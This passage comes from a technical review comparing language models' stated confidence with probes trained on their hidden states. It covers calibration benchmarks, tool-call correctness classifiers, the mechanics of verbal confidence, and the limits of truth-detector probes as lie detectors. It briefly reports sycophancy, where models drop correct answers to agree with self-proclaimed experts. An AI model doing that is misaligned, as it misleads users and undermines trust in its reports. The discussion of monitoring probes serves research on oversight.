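|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, forecasts | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, forecasts | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, forecasts | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-14B, EntityQuestions | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-14B, NQ-open | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

Each method is scored only on runs where it produces a number, so the figures for Qwen3-14B do not cover exactly the same runs. On NQ-open, the model wrote a usable confidence in 72% of runs.

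Most of this probe's ranking ability comes from differences between questions. When Xi and colleagues compared only right and wrong runs on the same question, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.65 for Qwen3-14B and 0.64 for Ministral-3-8B. Picking the run with the highest score was about as accurate as taking the majority answer. The probe behaves more like P(IK) than like P(True). A program can use it to select questions to pass to a person, but it is of little use for choosing among several answers to one question.

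### Decision models on JEVal

JEVal, a benchmark by Duan and colleagues, covers more systems than the probe studies. It compares 16 decision models with nine configurations of generative models on 10,938 choice and yes/no questions. The table shows a selection of the results. The Brier score here is the sum of squared errors over all options, so it can reach 2.

| System | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Brier score |
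|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision models** | | | |
| SII-Decision-27B | 79.2 | 0.015 | 0.279 |
| Jev | 78.4 | 0.053 | 0.287 |
| Kev-27B | 77.2 | 0.036 | 0.304 |
| Nimble-9B | 73.9 | 0.105 | 0.369 |
| Kev-0.8B | 49.6 | 0.043 | 0.617 |
| **Generative models, written probabilities** | | | |
| GPT-6-Luna, no reasoning | 80.9 | 0.116 | 0.297 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, reasoning | 80.4 | 0.078 | 0.316 |
| GPT-6-Sol, no reasoning | 79.9 | 0.131 | 0.322 |
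| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 79.5 | 0.101 | 0.319 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 73.8 | 0.170 | 0.446 |

The generative models had to return a JSON object. For a choice question, it contained the chosen option, a confidence and a probability for every option. For a yes/no question, it contained only the probability of "true". The team sampled at a temperature of 1, kept the first valid response, and used its numbers without rescaling probabilities that failed to sum to one or fitting a correction. The Kev and Intern-Decision models divided their logits by temperatures their developers had released, between 1.4 and 2.7. Dividing by a number above one makes the probabilities less extreme, so these models had a correction for overconfidence that the generative models lacked.

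SII-Decision-27B allows a cleaner comparison because it ran without a fitted temperature and learned from its backbone's reasoning, not from correct answers. When that backbone, Qwen3.8-27B, reasoned and then wrote its probabilities, its ECE was nearly seven times higher than SII-Decision-27B's. A readout can therefore be much better calibrated than written probabilities without learning from correct answers. However, training changed the backbone's weights, so this result provides little evidence about a head on a frozen model.

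Decision models are not always well calibrated either. Only eight of the 16 had a lower ECE than GLM-5.3-Flash, the best-calibrated generative configuration. Kev-0.8B was one of the eight, although it got half the questions wrong, which its poor Brier score reflects.

In overall probability error, the gap between the leading systems is small. GPT-6-Luna's ECE was more than twice Jev's, but their Brier scores were 0.297 and 0.287, partly because GPT-6-Luna was more accurate. The table has no AUROC, so it doesn't show whether Jev separates its right answers from its wrong ones any better. (On a smaller set of questions with computable probabilities, Jev's probabilities were less accurate than the written ones.)

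### Tool calls

A language model working as an agent writes commands, known as tool calls, for other programs. A wrong call can be harmless, such as searching for the wrong name, or damaging, such as deleting a user's files. In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers to predict whether a call is right. They used three unmodified Llama models, each with 3 or 8 billion weights.

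Their method, MICE, starts from the final tool call and works in three steps:

1. The program multiplies the hidden states of every earlier layer by the model's output matrix, which gives a rough draft of the call at each layer.
2. A separate language model measures how similar each draft is to the final call.
3. A logistic regression or a random forest (an average over many decision trees) turns these similarities, together with the probability of the call's tokens, into a probability that the call is right.

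The idea is that a call that forms gradually over the later layers deserves more trust than one that changes drastically in the last few. The classifiers were trained on 1,500 labelled calls and tested on 750.

Subramani and colleagues compared MICE with token probabilities, which are an untrained readout, rather than with a written percentage. They also recalibrated the token probabilities with the same 1,500 labels, which makes the comparison fairer than the ones above. The raw token probabilities had errors of 0.18 to 0.31 on a smoothed version of ECE. Recalibration cut these to 0.03 to 0.05, the same range as MICE.

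The difference appeared when the probabilities decided which calls to run. Suppose a right call gains 1, a wrong call loses $c$, and skipping a call gains 0. The program should then run a call only if its probability of being right exceeds $c/(1+c)$, which is 0.9 when $c = 9$. The random forest's gain per call, averaged over all such thresholds, was 0.144 on Llama3-8B, compared with 0.118 for the better of the two recalibrated baselines. On the other two models, it gained 0.104 against 0.063 and 0.095 against 0.057. Calibration was about equal, so the extra gain must come from separating right calls from wrong ones more accurately.

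The random forest needed only 300 labelled calls to beat the better recalibration method trained on all 1,500. With 150 or fewer, recalibration worked better. MICE did only about as well as the recalibrated token probabilities on tools missing from its training data.

### Scale and ranking

The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they were trained on thousands of labels, while the written probabilities usually came from a model given no labels for the task. A fairer test also uses the labels to correct the written probabilities.

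The usual correction replaces each written probability with the success rate observed at that value. For Eternis-Forecaster, 0.93 would become 0.70 and 0.75 would become 0.44. Isotonic regression does this with a curve that never falls, so it can correct the scale of the probabilities but not their ranking. If a model writes "90%" after both its right and wrong answers, the curve cannot separate them. The forecaster's written probabilities already ranked its forecasts as well as the probe did, so a correction might remove most of the probe's advantage there. Sarfati and colleagues report no such correction for the forecasts.

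The figures from Xi and colleagues allow a rough split of the probe's advantage into scale and ranking. The reliability term of the Brier score is at least the square of the ECE, because an average of squared gaps is never smaller than the square of the average gap. On EntityQuestions, the written confidence of Qwen3-14B had a Brier score of 0.455 and an ECE of 0.529. Correcting its scale perfectly would remove at least $0.529^2 = 0.28$ and leave at most about 0.175. The probe scored 0.097, so scale accounts for at least 78% of the difference between the two scores and ranking for at most 22%. Even a constant forecast equal to the model's accuracy of 26.7% would have scored 0.196, far better than the written confidence.

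### The same labels for both methods

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, gave both methods the same labels. Like P(IK), their estimates were of how likely a model is to answer a question correctly, made before it answers. They measured the true value as the share of correct answers among 100 samples per question. They tested three models on 5,107 questions from seven datasets covering factual knowledge, mathematics and exam questions.

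For stated confidence, the model is prompted to reason about its uncertainty and then write the probability that it will answer correctly. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether it can answer correctly. The probe is a linear head on the hidden state of the last input token, averaged over all layers. Its training set ranged from 348 questions for GPQA to 12,000 for MATH. Yang and colleagues used the same training questions to fit isotonic regressions for stated confidence and P(True).

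The table gives unweighted averages over the seven datasets. The last column is Spearman's rank correlation between confidence and the true success rate, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no correlation. It replaces AUROC because the target is a proportion rather than a right-or-wrong label.

| Model | Method | ECE | Brier score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | Stated confidence | 0.228 | 0.184 | 0.21 |
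| | Stated, corrected | 0.043 | 0.098 | 0.20 |
| | Probe | 0.038 | 0.073 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | Stated confidence | 0.278 | 0.238 | 0.16 |
| | Stated, corrected | 0.053 | 0.099 | 0.17 |
| | Probe | 0.045 | 0.078 | 0.40 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Stated confidence | 0.122 | 0.085 | 0.49 |
| | Stated, corrected | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.49 |
| | Probe | 0.065 | 0.073 | 0.36 |

For Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B, the correction removes nearly all of the probe's advantage in ECE and closes 78% and 87% of the gap in Brier score, respectively. A Brier gap of 0.02 to 0.03 remains, alongside the probe's much better ranking, which the correction barely changes.

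For gpt-oss-20b, stated confidence ranked the questions better than the probe did. After correction, it also had a lower Brier score than the probe on six datasets and tied on the seventh. Across all three models, the probe had the lower Brier score in 12 of 21 comparisons, and corrected stated confidence had the lower score in eight.

An untrained readout can also supply some of the ranking that stated confidence lacks. On Qwen3-8B, corrected P(True) had an average Brier score of 0.087, only 0.009 worse than the probe's. Reading a probability directly therefore closes about three fifths of the gap between corrected stated confidence and the probe on this model, and the other two fifths is the advantage of training on hidden states.

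Having few labels also hurts the probe more than it hurts a simple correction of P(True). With 348 training questions for GPQA, the Qwen3-8B probe had a rank correlation of −0.01 on the test questions, so it ranked them no better than chance. Corrected P(True) reached 0.29 with the same labels.

In this comparison, the model gave its confidence before answering, which suits a program that has to decide which model should get a question. The probes on forecasts and factual questions also read the model's reasoning, and the written confidence there came after the answer, so the remaining gap could differ.

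### Other checks on the advantage

Sarfati and colleagues corrected written confidence in a smaller test on competition mathematics. They trained a Qwen3-8B model to write calibrated confidence and then froze it. A probe trained on 3,999 problems from an easier benchmark had an ECE of 0.143 on 580 competition answers, compared with 0.125 for the corrected written confidence. The probe still ranked the answers best, with an AUROC of 0.929. The next best method, which used token probabilities, had an AUROC of 0.865.

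*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a similar pattern with Platt scaling, a correction that fits a logistic curve. Before the correction, a small multilayer probe had the lowest ECE, at 0.125, compared with 0.130 for the best signal from the model's output. Afterwards, the output signals were much more competitive on ECE, but a linear probe kept a slight lead on Brier score.

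Training on labels can also help without hidden states. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) compares a probe with a classifier that uses only text features. The probe had an AUROC of 0.814 on a 4B model and 0.809 on an 8B model, while the text classifier had 0.778 and 0.773. On both models, the text classifier's gain over chance (0.5) was nearly nine tenths of the probe's. Comparing a probe only with untrained stated confidence therefore overstates how much the hidden states contribute, since a classifier trained on the text might also have beaten the stated confidence.

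### Size and consistency of the advantage

Without a correction, probes nearly always have a lower ECE than written confidence. This was true in all eight comparisons by Xi and colleagues, all five forecasting comparisons by Sarfati and colleagues, and 17 of the 21 by Yang and colleagues. The four exceptions all involve gpt-oss-20b. In the other comparisons, the probes' ECE was lower by a factor of 1.3 (Eternis-Forecaster on Al Jazeera questions) to 40 (Olmo-3-7B on SimpleQA). Most of this variation comes from written confidence, whose ECE ranged from below 0.01 to above 0.6, while the probes' ECE was mostly below 0.15.

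The advantage in ranking is smaller and less consistent. The probe's AUROC was higher than that of the written confidence by 0.10 and 0.12 on two sets of factual questions for Qwen3-14B, and by 0.11 on GLM-4.5-Air's forecasts after the leakage control. Eternis-Forecaster's probe had no advantage, and the probes for gpt-oss-20b ranked questions worse than the written confidence on six of seven datasets. An engineer with a few hundred labels can test for this advantage by correcting the written confidence and then comparing its Brier score with the probe's on held-out examples.

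## What stated confidence and a trained readout each measure

Recalibration can fix the scale of a model's stated confidence but not how it ranks answers, and that ranking often differs from a probe's. Stated confidence and the probe's output may measure different things. Researchers have tested this by altering a model's hidden states to see how its stated confidence changes, and by looking for things other than correctness that a probe could be detecting.

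### How a model produces a written confidence

Suppose a prompt contains a question, the model's answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence and finally the word "Confidence:". The model might compute its confidence at the final colon, or it might compute it while processing the answer and only retrieve it at the colon. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these two explanations in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, using Gemma 3 27B and mostly trivia questions.

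The hidden state at the line break after the answer cannot reflect the later request for a confidence rating, because the model's attention covers only the current and earlier positions. If changing that state changes the rating, the model had already computed something like confidence before the request.

The team first tried steering, which means adding a vector to a hidden state while the model runs. To get the vector, they took the average hidden state for high-confidence answers and subtracted the average for low-confidence answers. Stated confidence rose when they added this vector at the line break and fell when they subtracted it, with the strongest effect at layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, steering worked best at layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token after the line break or at the colon just before the answer, where the model chooses the answer's first word.

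A second experiment replaced the input vectors of the answer tokens with averages, which removed the information about what the answer was. The model's confidence rating fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break, in a single layer, brought part of the confidence back. Moving the line-break state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, though the question and answer were unchanged. Swaps between two high-confidence questions had no such effect, so the state must carry confidence as well as the content of the answer.

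The team blocked attention between tokens to trace how confidence information reaches the output. With a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking the final colon's attention to the line break changed the digit in up to 21% of cases. Blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer changed it in about 10%, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed it in about 20%, and this effect peaked about six to eight layers earlier. The model thus gathers confidence information from the answer, stores it at the line break and reads it at the colon. The last step did not show up with a longer prompt, perhaps because the information could travel through the hundred or so tokens between the line break and the colon.

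Kumaran and colleagues think this is the main route but not the only one, because most of the interventions had partial effects. They found the same storage position in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

The stored signal also contains information beyond the token probabilities. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. Despite this extra information, the stated confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than the average log-probability of the answer tokens did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

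### Nearly orthogonal directions

A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. If stated confidence were the model's estimate of its chance of being right, a probe for the stated number and a probe for the actual success rate should have similar directions. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared these directions in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used one prompt to get an answer without mentioning confidence, and another to get a confidence without an answer. They measured the success rate over 50 sampled answers per question.

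In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variance in the success rate and 85% of the variance in stated confidence. The cosine similarity between their weight vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

Two probes with nearly orthogonal weights can still give almost the same scores, so a low cosine between their weights doesn't by itself show that they measure different things. For example, hidden states might consist of three uncorrelated numbers with standard deviations of 10, 0.1 and 0.1. Probes with weights (0.1, 1, 0) and (0.1, 0, 1) would then have a cosine of 0.01, but their scores would have a correlation of 0.99, because nearly all the variation in the scores comes from the first number. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that the ordinary cosine explained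 56% of the variation in how well truth probes transferred between datasets, while a cosine that weights each direction by how much the hidden states vary along it explained 98%.

Miao and Ungar also extracted ten directions for each quantity, and the two sets were about as far apart as random ones. The relation depends on the method and the prompt. When they used differences between average hidden states instead of probe weights, the cosine between the two quantities' directions reached +0.26 with the confidence-only prompt but fell to −0.63 with a prompt for both a confidence and a solution. They attribute the reversal to interference from reasoning, but that prompt puts the confidence first, and they read the hidden states before the model writes anything. The request for a solution may therefore be enough to cause the reversal.

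The direction for stated confidence controls the number the model writes. Steering along it could move Mistral-7B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems anywhere between 23% and 99%. When Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to set the steering strength for each question, stated confidence came much closer to the true success rate. The model's hidden states therefore held information about its accuracy that its original stated confidence did not reflect.

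### Confidence as readiness to commit

A model's stated confidence may be a better guide to whether it will commit to an answer than to whether the answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence. In a second step, the model saw its answer again and either committed to showing it to a user or replied "I don't know". The first step included no mention of this choice. Kumaran then computed two AUROCs for the same ratings, one for separating committed from withheld answers and one for separating right from wrong answers.

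In four models answering two question sets without reasoning, stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13. For the rescaled probabilities of the answer letters, the median difference was 0.02. In four reasoning models on four question sets, stated confidence predicted the decision better in 15 of 16 cases, with a median difference of 0.16.

Stated confidence could predict a model's decision to answer better than it predicts correctness, even if it were only a noisy estimate of correctness. If the model withholds every answer it rates below 60% and gives the rest, the rating predicts the decision perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but noise in the estimate still limits how well it predicts correctness.

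To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of each rating that the letter probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but was at chance for correctness (0.49). Kumaran argues that leftover noise would predict neither, and so takes this as evidence of a separate commitment signal. But if the model applies its 60% threshold to the noisy rating, the noise also affects the decision and would produce the same result. Under either explanation, stated confidence adds information about what the model will do beyond what the letter probabilities provide.

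Hidden states showed a similar pattern. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe at the position just after the answer predicted, with an AUROC of 0.94, whether the model would later withhold that answer, although the model had not yet seen the prompt that offered the choice. A probe for correctness at the same position reached only 0.66. Steering the model towards low confidence along the part of the stated-confidence direction that does not overlap with the letter-probability direction made it withhold more answers. Kumaran did not run this test on Gemma 3 because the two directions overlapped heavily in that model (cosine 0.80). Models may therefore differ in how far they separate the two signals.

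A reasoning model that reaches an answer can similarly stop or write "Wait" and check again. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in three 32-billion-weight models in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. The models proposed an answer about eight times per reasoning trace on average, but about 87% of traces contained only one distinct answer. The team asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 9 at each proposal, then extracted one direction separating high from low ratings and another separating final proposals from earlier ones.

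In Olmo 3 32B, adding the confidence direction lowered the probability of a backtracking word such as "Wait" by 0.22, and subtracting the direction raised it by 0.36. The commitment direction had about the same total effect on that probability, but much less effect on the stated rating. Across the three models, the confidence direction could change the rating by a total of 4.3 to 6.1 points, depending on the model, and the commitment direction by only 0.6 to 1.2. The commitment direction seems to act close to the output, by making words like "But" and "However" more or less likely.

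The two directions had an average cosine of 0.028 near the layers where steering worked best, yet one of them strongly affects the behaviour that defines the other, so nearly orthogonal directions can still be causally connected. Cheng and colleagues also note that steering shows what a direction can do, but not how much the model normally relies on it. Without steering, the correlation between stated confidence and the decision to stop was only 0.15. In some traces, the model settled for an answer because it had already spent so long on the problem.

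### Belief, correctness and what goes with correctness

The Gemma 4 experiment trained one probe for decisions and another for correctness on the same hidden states, changing only the labels. A correctness probe gets its labels from a grader outside the model, and it learns to use any feature of the hidden state that predicts the grade.

Suppose a model answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney. It may have learned this from misleading text and use it consistently, in which case it believes a wrong answer. Or it may represent Canberra as the capital but answer Sydney because the user insisted. A head that reads belief should give a high score in the first case and a low one in the second. A perfect predictor of correctness gives a low score in both. So does a head that scores all geography answers low because the model often gets them wrong, but it also gives a low score when the model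 correctly answers Canberra.

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) illustrates this last problem with a model that makes many mistakes about history but answers questions about Abraham Lincoln correctly. A head that has learned to recognise history questions will predict errors on the Lincoln questions too. Its score can be useful on average without measuring the model's knowledge of Lincoln.

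### Control tasks

A probe can also score well by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, examined probes that identified parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an older language model. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed tag, chosen at random from 45, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Because the tags are random, a probe can only succeed by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

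| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The first two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one could have reached that accuracy while relying much less on ELMo's representation of grammar. This is a reason to prefer small heads for learning what a backbone represents, though the difference doesn't matter to an engineer who only wants accurate predictions.

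Control tasks detect memorising but not reliance on a real feature that is merely correlated with the right label. Detecting that requires a different control, such as a classifier given only the wording, or a test set in which the feature no longer predicts the label.

### Truth detectors and negation

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks on the hidden states of Facebook's language model OPT 6.7B to tell true statements from false ones. They used 6,084 statements about six subjects, including animals, cities and chemical elements. They trained on five subjects and tested on the sixth, to check that the detector had learned something about truth in general. The accuracy was good.

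Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the detectors on a LLaMA model with about 30 billion weights. The detectors were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts, a subject left out of training. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and accuracy fell to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. So the detectors often gave a statement and its negation the same verdict. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy to only 53–60%.

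Negation is a natural test of belief, because anyone who thinks a claim is 90% likely should think its negation is 10% likely. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the detectors had learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not in general. They object that training on labelled statements cannot by itself distinguish truth from everything that accompanies it. They consider whether language models have beliefs an open empirical question.

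*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) later found that the outcome depends partly on the layer. Probes trained on simple facts were almost perfect from layer 4, but those from layers 4 to 10 ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well. This does not fully explain the earlier failure, since Levinstein and Herrmann read layers 52 to 60 of a 60-layer model.

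*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) adds the control for wording. It compares the truth probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023 for Llama 2 13B and 70B with a classifier that uses only the words. After training on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, the word classifier scored 0.49 on Spanish–English translations, which is chance, while both probes scored 0.97. The probes must therefore have detected something beyond wording. But when trained only on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones, the word classifier got every answer wrong. The 13B probe did nearly as badly, scoring 0.07, and the 70B probe scored 0.55. Whether a probing method finds something close to truth or a surface pattern can thus depend on the training set.

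### Question difficulty and private knowledge

The main alternative explanation for a correctness head's accuracy is that it may be detecting how difficult the question is, not whether a particular answer is right. Xi and colleagues' probe, for instance, was much better at finding questions the model could answer than at finding the right answer among several sampled answers.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split. Across questions, a baseline using question features predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states did, but the hidden states still helped distinguish between two answers to the same question. Among answers that stated no conclusion in their first 48 tokens, a probe predicted eventual correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, though the sample included only 45 wrong answers.

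If a head reads only a question's difficulty, a head trained on another model's hidden states for the same questions should work just as well. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with three models of 7 to 9 billion weights. They trained probes to predict whether a target model would answer correctly, using either the target's own hidden states or another model's. Probes using the other model's states did about as well for two of the three targets on factual questions, and for all three in mathematics.

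There could still be a private signal despite this result. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a sign that one knows the answer is also a sign that the other does. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions that exactly one of the two models got right. On these questions, the target's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. The 5% may overstate the private signal, because any sign that the other model succeeded now points to the wrong label. Still, the results suggest that remembering a fact produces a signal specific to the model, whereas success in mathematics depends mostly on how hard the problem is for any model.

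*Would this change your answer?* (2026) ran a comparable experiment on what models say about themselves and found no evidence that they have private knowledge of their own behaviour. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each learned to predict both their own behaviour and the other's. With the same training data, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

### Where correctness probes transfer

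In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad and colleagues found that error detectors often fail on new tasks without retraining. A head that reads one general signal of correctness should work on those tasks. The researchers also found that a model's hidden states can contain the right answer when its output is wrong. Both findings are consistent with models having several task-specific signals of truth instead of a single one.

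Probes transfer best between similar tasks. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a probe for deciding when a model should abandon a line of reasoning transferred in both directions between school mathematics and olympiad problems, and it beat every baseline. Xi and colleagues' trivia-trained probe transferred to other factual questions. On competition mathematics, it still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

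Transfer between less similar tasks can work in only one direction. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) trained probes to predict how a model would judge its own answer when asked to verify it. A probe trained on MNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, reached an AUROC of 0.934 on trivia, but one trained on trivia reached only 0.587 on MNLI.

How well probes transfer to other datasets also depends on the backbone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared probes with a baseline that always guesses the more common label. Probes on a Llama model kept 81% of their lead over this baseline on other datasets. Probes on a Gemma model had the largest lead on their own data but did worse than the baseline on other datasets. The study links Llama's result to a training stage that dealt with factuality and refusals,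 but a comparison of three models cannot confirm this.

A general signal can exist even when a probe transfers poorly. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. Training on several datasets and testing on one left out raised these results by 23 to 42 points. Training on a single dataset cannot separate the general signal from dataset-specific signals that work equally well there.

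Ying and colleagues found the same with Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked on the other four. Nearly all of them failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic answers, where the model drops its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A probe trained on all the data together worked on every case, including sycophantic answers.

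Sycophancy is an imperfect test of belief. When a model gives one answer to a neutral question and another to a user with a doctorate in the subject, its belief may have changed, because the user's expertise is evidence. In that case, a belief detector should not flag the new answer.

### Experiments that could separate belief from correctness

A head can therefore predict correctness well without measuring what the model believes. This hardly matters for routing support tickets as long as new tickets resemble the old ones, but it matters when someone uses the head to detect lies or applies it where the features it relies on no longer correlate with correctness. The table shows where a head that measures belief should behave differently from one that relies on features correlated with correctness.

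| Experiment | Head that reads belief | Head that relies on accompanying features |
|---|---|---|
| Negate a statement | Score changes from $p$ to about $1-p$ | Score may hardly change |
| Compare two conflicting answers to one question | At most one gets a high score | Both may get the same score |
| Train the model to accept a falsehood | Score for the falsehood rises | Score may stay the same |
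| Have the model write something it represents as false | Score is low | Score may be high |
| Train the head on another model's hidden states | Accuracy falls where the models disagree | Accuracy stays about the same |
| Steer along the head's direction | The model's answers and inferences change | No consistent change |

Passing any one of these tests isn't enough to show that a head reads the model's beliefs. A head that detects whether the model has successfully recalled a fact would pass several of them, although recalling a fact isn't the same as believing it. Steering has a separate problem. Ying and colleagues found that directions specific to one kind of truth made their model favour correct answers more strongly, but the general direction, which is the best candidate for a single representation of truth, made its answers slightly worse.

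The most informative experiment is to train a model on a falsehood, because a head that measures belief should then score it opposite to one that measures correctness. Researchers would first have to show that the model uses the false claim, for example by drawing conclusions from it in tasks that never mention it directly. They could then apply a head fitted before the new training. If the backbone's other representations have stayed stable enough for the old head to work on unrelated questions, a high score for the falsehood would suggest that the head measures belief, and a low score would suggest that it measures some other sign of correctness.

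## Where stated confidence does as well or better

Most of the written percentages in the earlier comparisons came from models that had not been trained to state them accurately. Such training can close much of the gap to a trained readout. On some questions, a model that reasons first writes better probabilities even without this training.

### Chat models in 2023

Asking the first widely used chat models for a percentage often worked better than using their answer probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 70B Chat on trivia, science exam questions (SciQ) and TruthfulQA. Token probabilities were not available for many such models, so the team estimated answer probabilities by sampling ten answers per question and taking the share of the most common one. For stated confidence, they asked for either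 one guess with a probability, or several guesses with a probability each, of which they used the highest. The table gives ECE.

| Model and questions | Share of ten samples | Written, one guess | Written, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, trivia | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| ChatGPT, SciQ | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| ChatGPT, TruthfulQA | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, trivia | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
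| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

On trivia, asking for one written guess was enough to halve the error. On the other two sets, most of the improvement came from asking for four guesses. Tian and colleagues compare this with a finding from psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives.

Written confidence had a smaller advantage for Claude 1 and Llama 2, and part of the advantage came from how the probabilities were scaled. After the team fitted a temperature to each method, the sampled probabilities had a lower Brier score on trivia than a single written guess for four of the five models. Written confidence still did better on TruthfulQA for all five.

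Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with a probability taken from the model without a trained head. Training on human feedback had probably made that probability worse, because it rewards a model for concentrating probability on the preferred answer, not for matching how often each answer is right. They did not test a head trained on hidden states, and outsiders could not have built one for the four closed models. Their result is therefore compatible with the later results in which probes beat stated confidence.

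### Questions with computable probabilities

Jev was better calibrated than any of the generative models on JEVal's ordinary questions. But Duan and colleagues also tested it on 200 questions whose exact probabilities can be calculated, and its errors on those were the largest of any model.

In each question, a bag holds known numbers of tickets labelled A, B, C and D. One ticket is drawn at random, and the system must give the probability of each label. In 100 "prior" questions, the ticket counts are the only relevant information. In 100 "posterior" questions, the system also knows how likely a clue, X, is for each label and whether X occurred.

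Bayes' rule gives the answer to a posterior item. If $\pi_k$ is the share of tickets with label $k$ and $\ell_k$ the probability of X for that label, then

$$P(k \mid X) = \frac{\pi_k \ell_k}{\sum_j \pi_j \ell_j}.$$

Here is an example with 100 tickets, in which X occurred:

| Label | Tickets | Probability of X | Product | Probability after seeing X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 0.20 | 0.072 | 0.19 |
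| B | 28 | 0.50 | 0.140 | 0.38 |
| C | 20 | 0.60 | 0.120 | 0.32 |
| D | 16 | 0.25 | 0.040 | 0.11 |

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.372, gives the last column. The clue changes the most likely label from A, at 0.36, to B, at 0.38.

The next table shows the average difference, in percentage points, between each system's probability for the most likely label and the true probability. The last column shows how often each system chose that label in the posterior items.

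| System | Error, prior | Error, posterior | Right choice, posterior (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 53.75 | 28.12 | 67 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 2.85 | 12.37 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no reasoning | 9.90 | 18.67 | 43 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 0.10 | 0.79 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning | 0.00 | 0.00 | 93 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, reasoning | 0.00 | 0.15 | 99 |

Jev chose the most likely label in all 100 prior items, but gave it an average probability of 89% when its true probability averaged 36%. A program that acts on any probability above 80% would act on a typical ticket and be right only about a third of the time.

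Jev's 89% would make more sense as its confidence that A is the most likely label. On most questions with one right answer in the text, that confidence and the probability of the answer are nearly the same, so training on such questions may not teach a model to distinguish them. The prompts may also have contributed. Jev and the generative models were all asked for the probability of each label, but only the generative models were explicitly warned against giving the probability that a label is the most likely one. Jev was the only decision model in this test, so others may do better.

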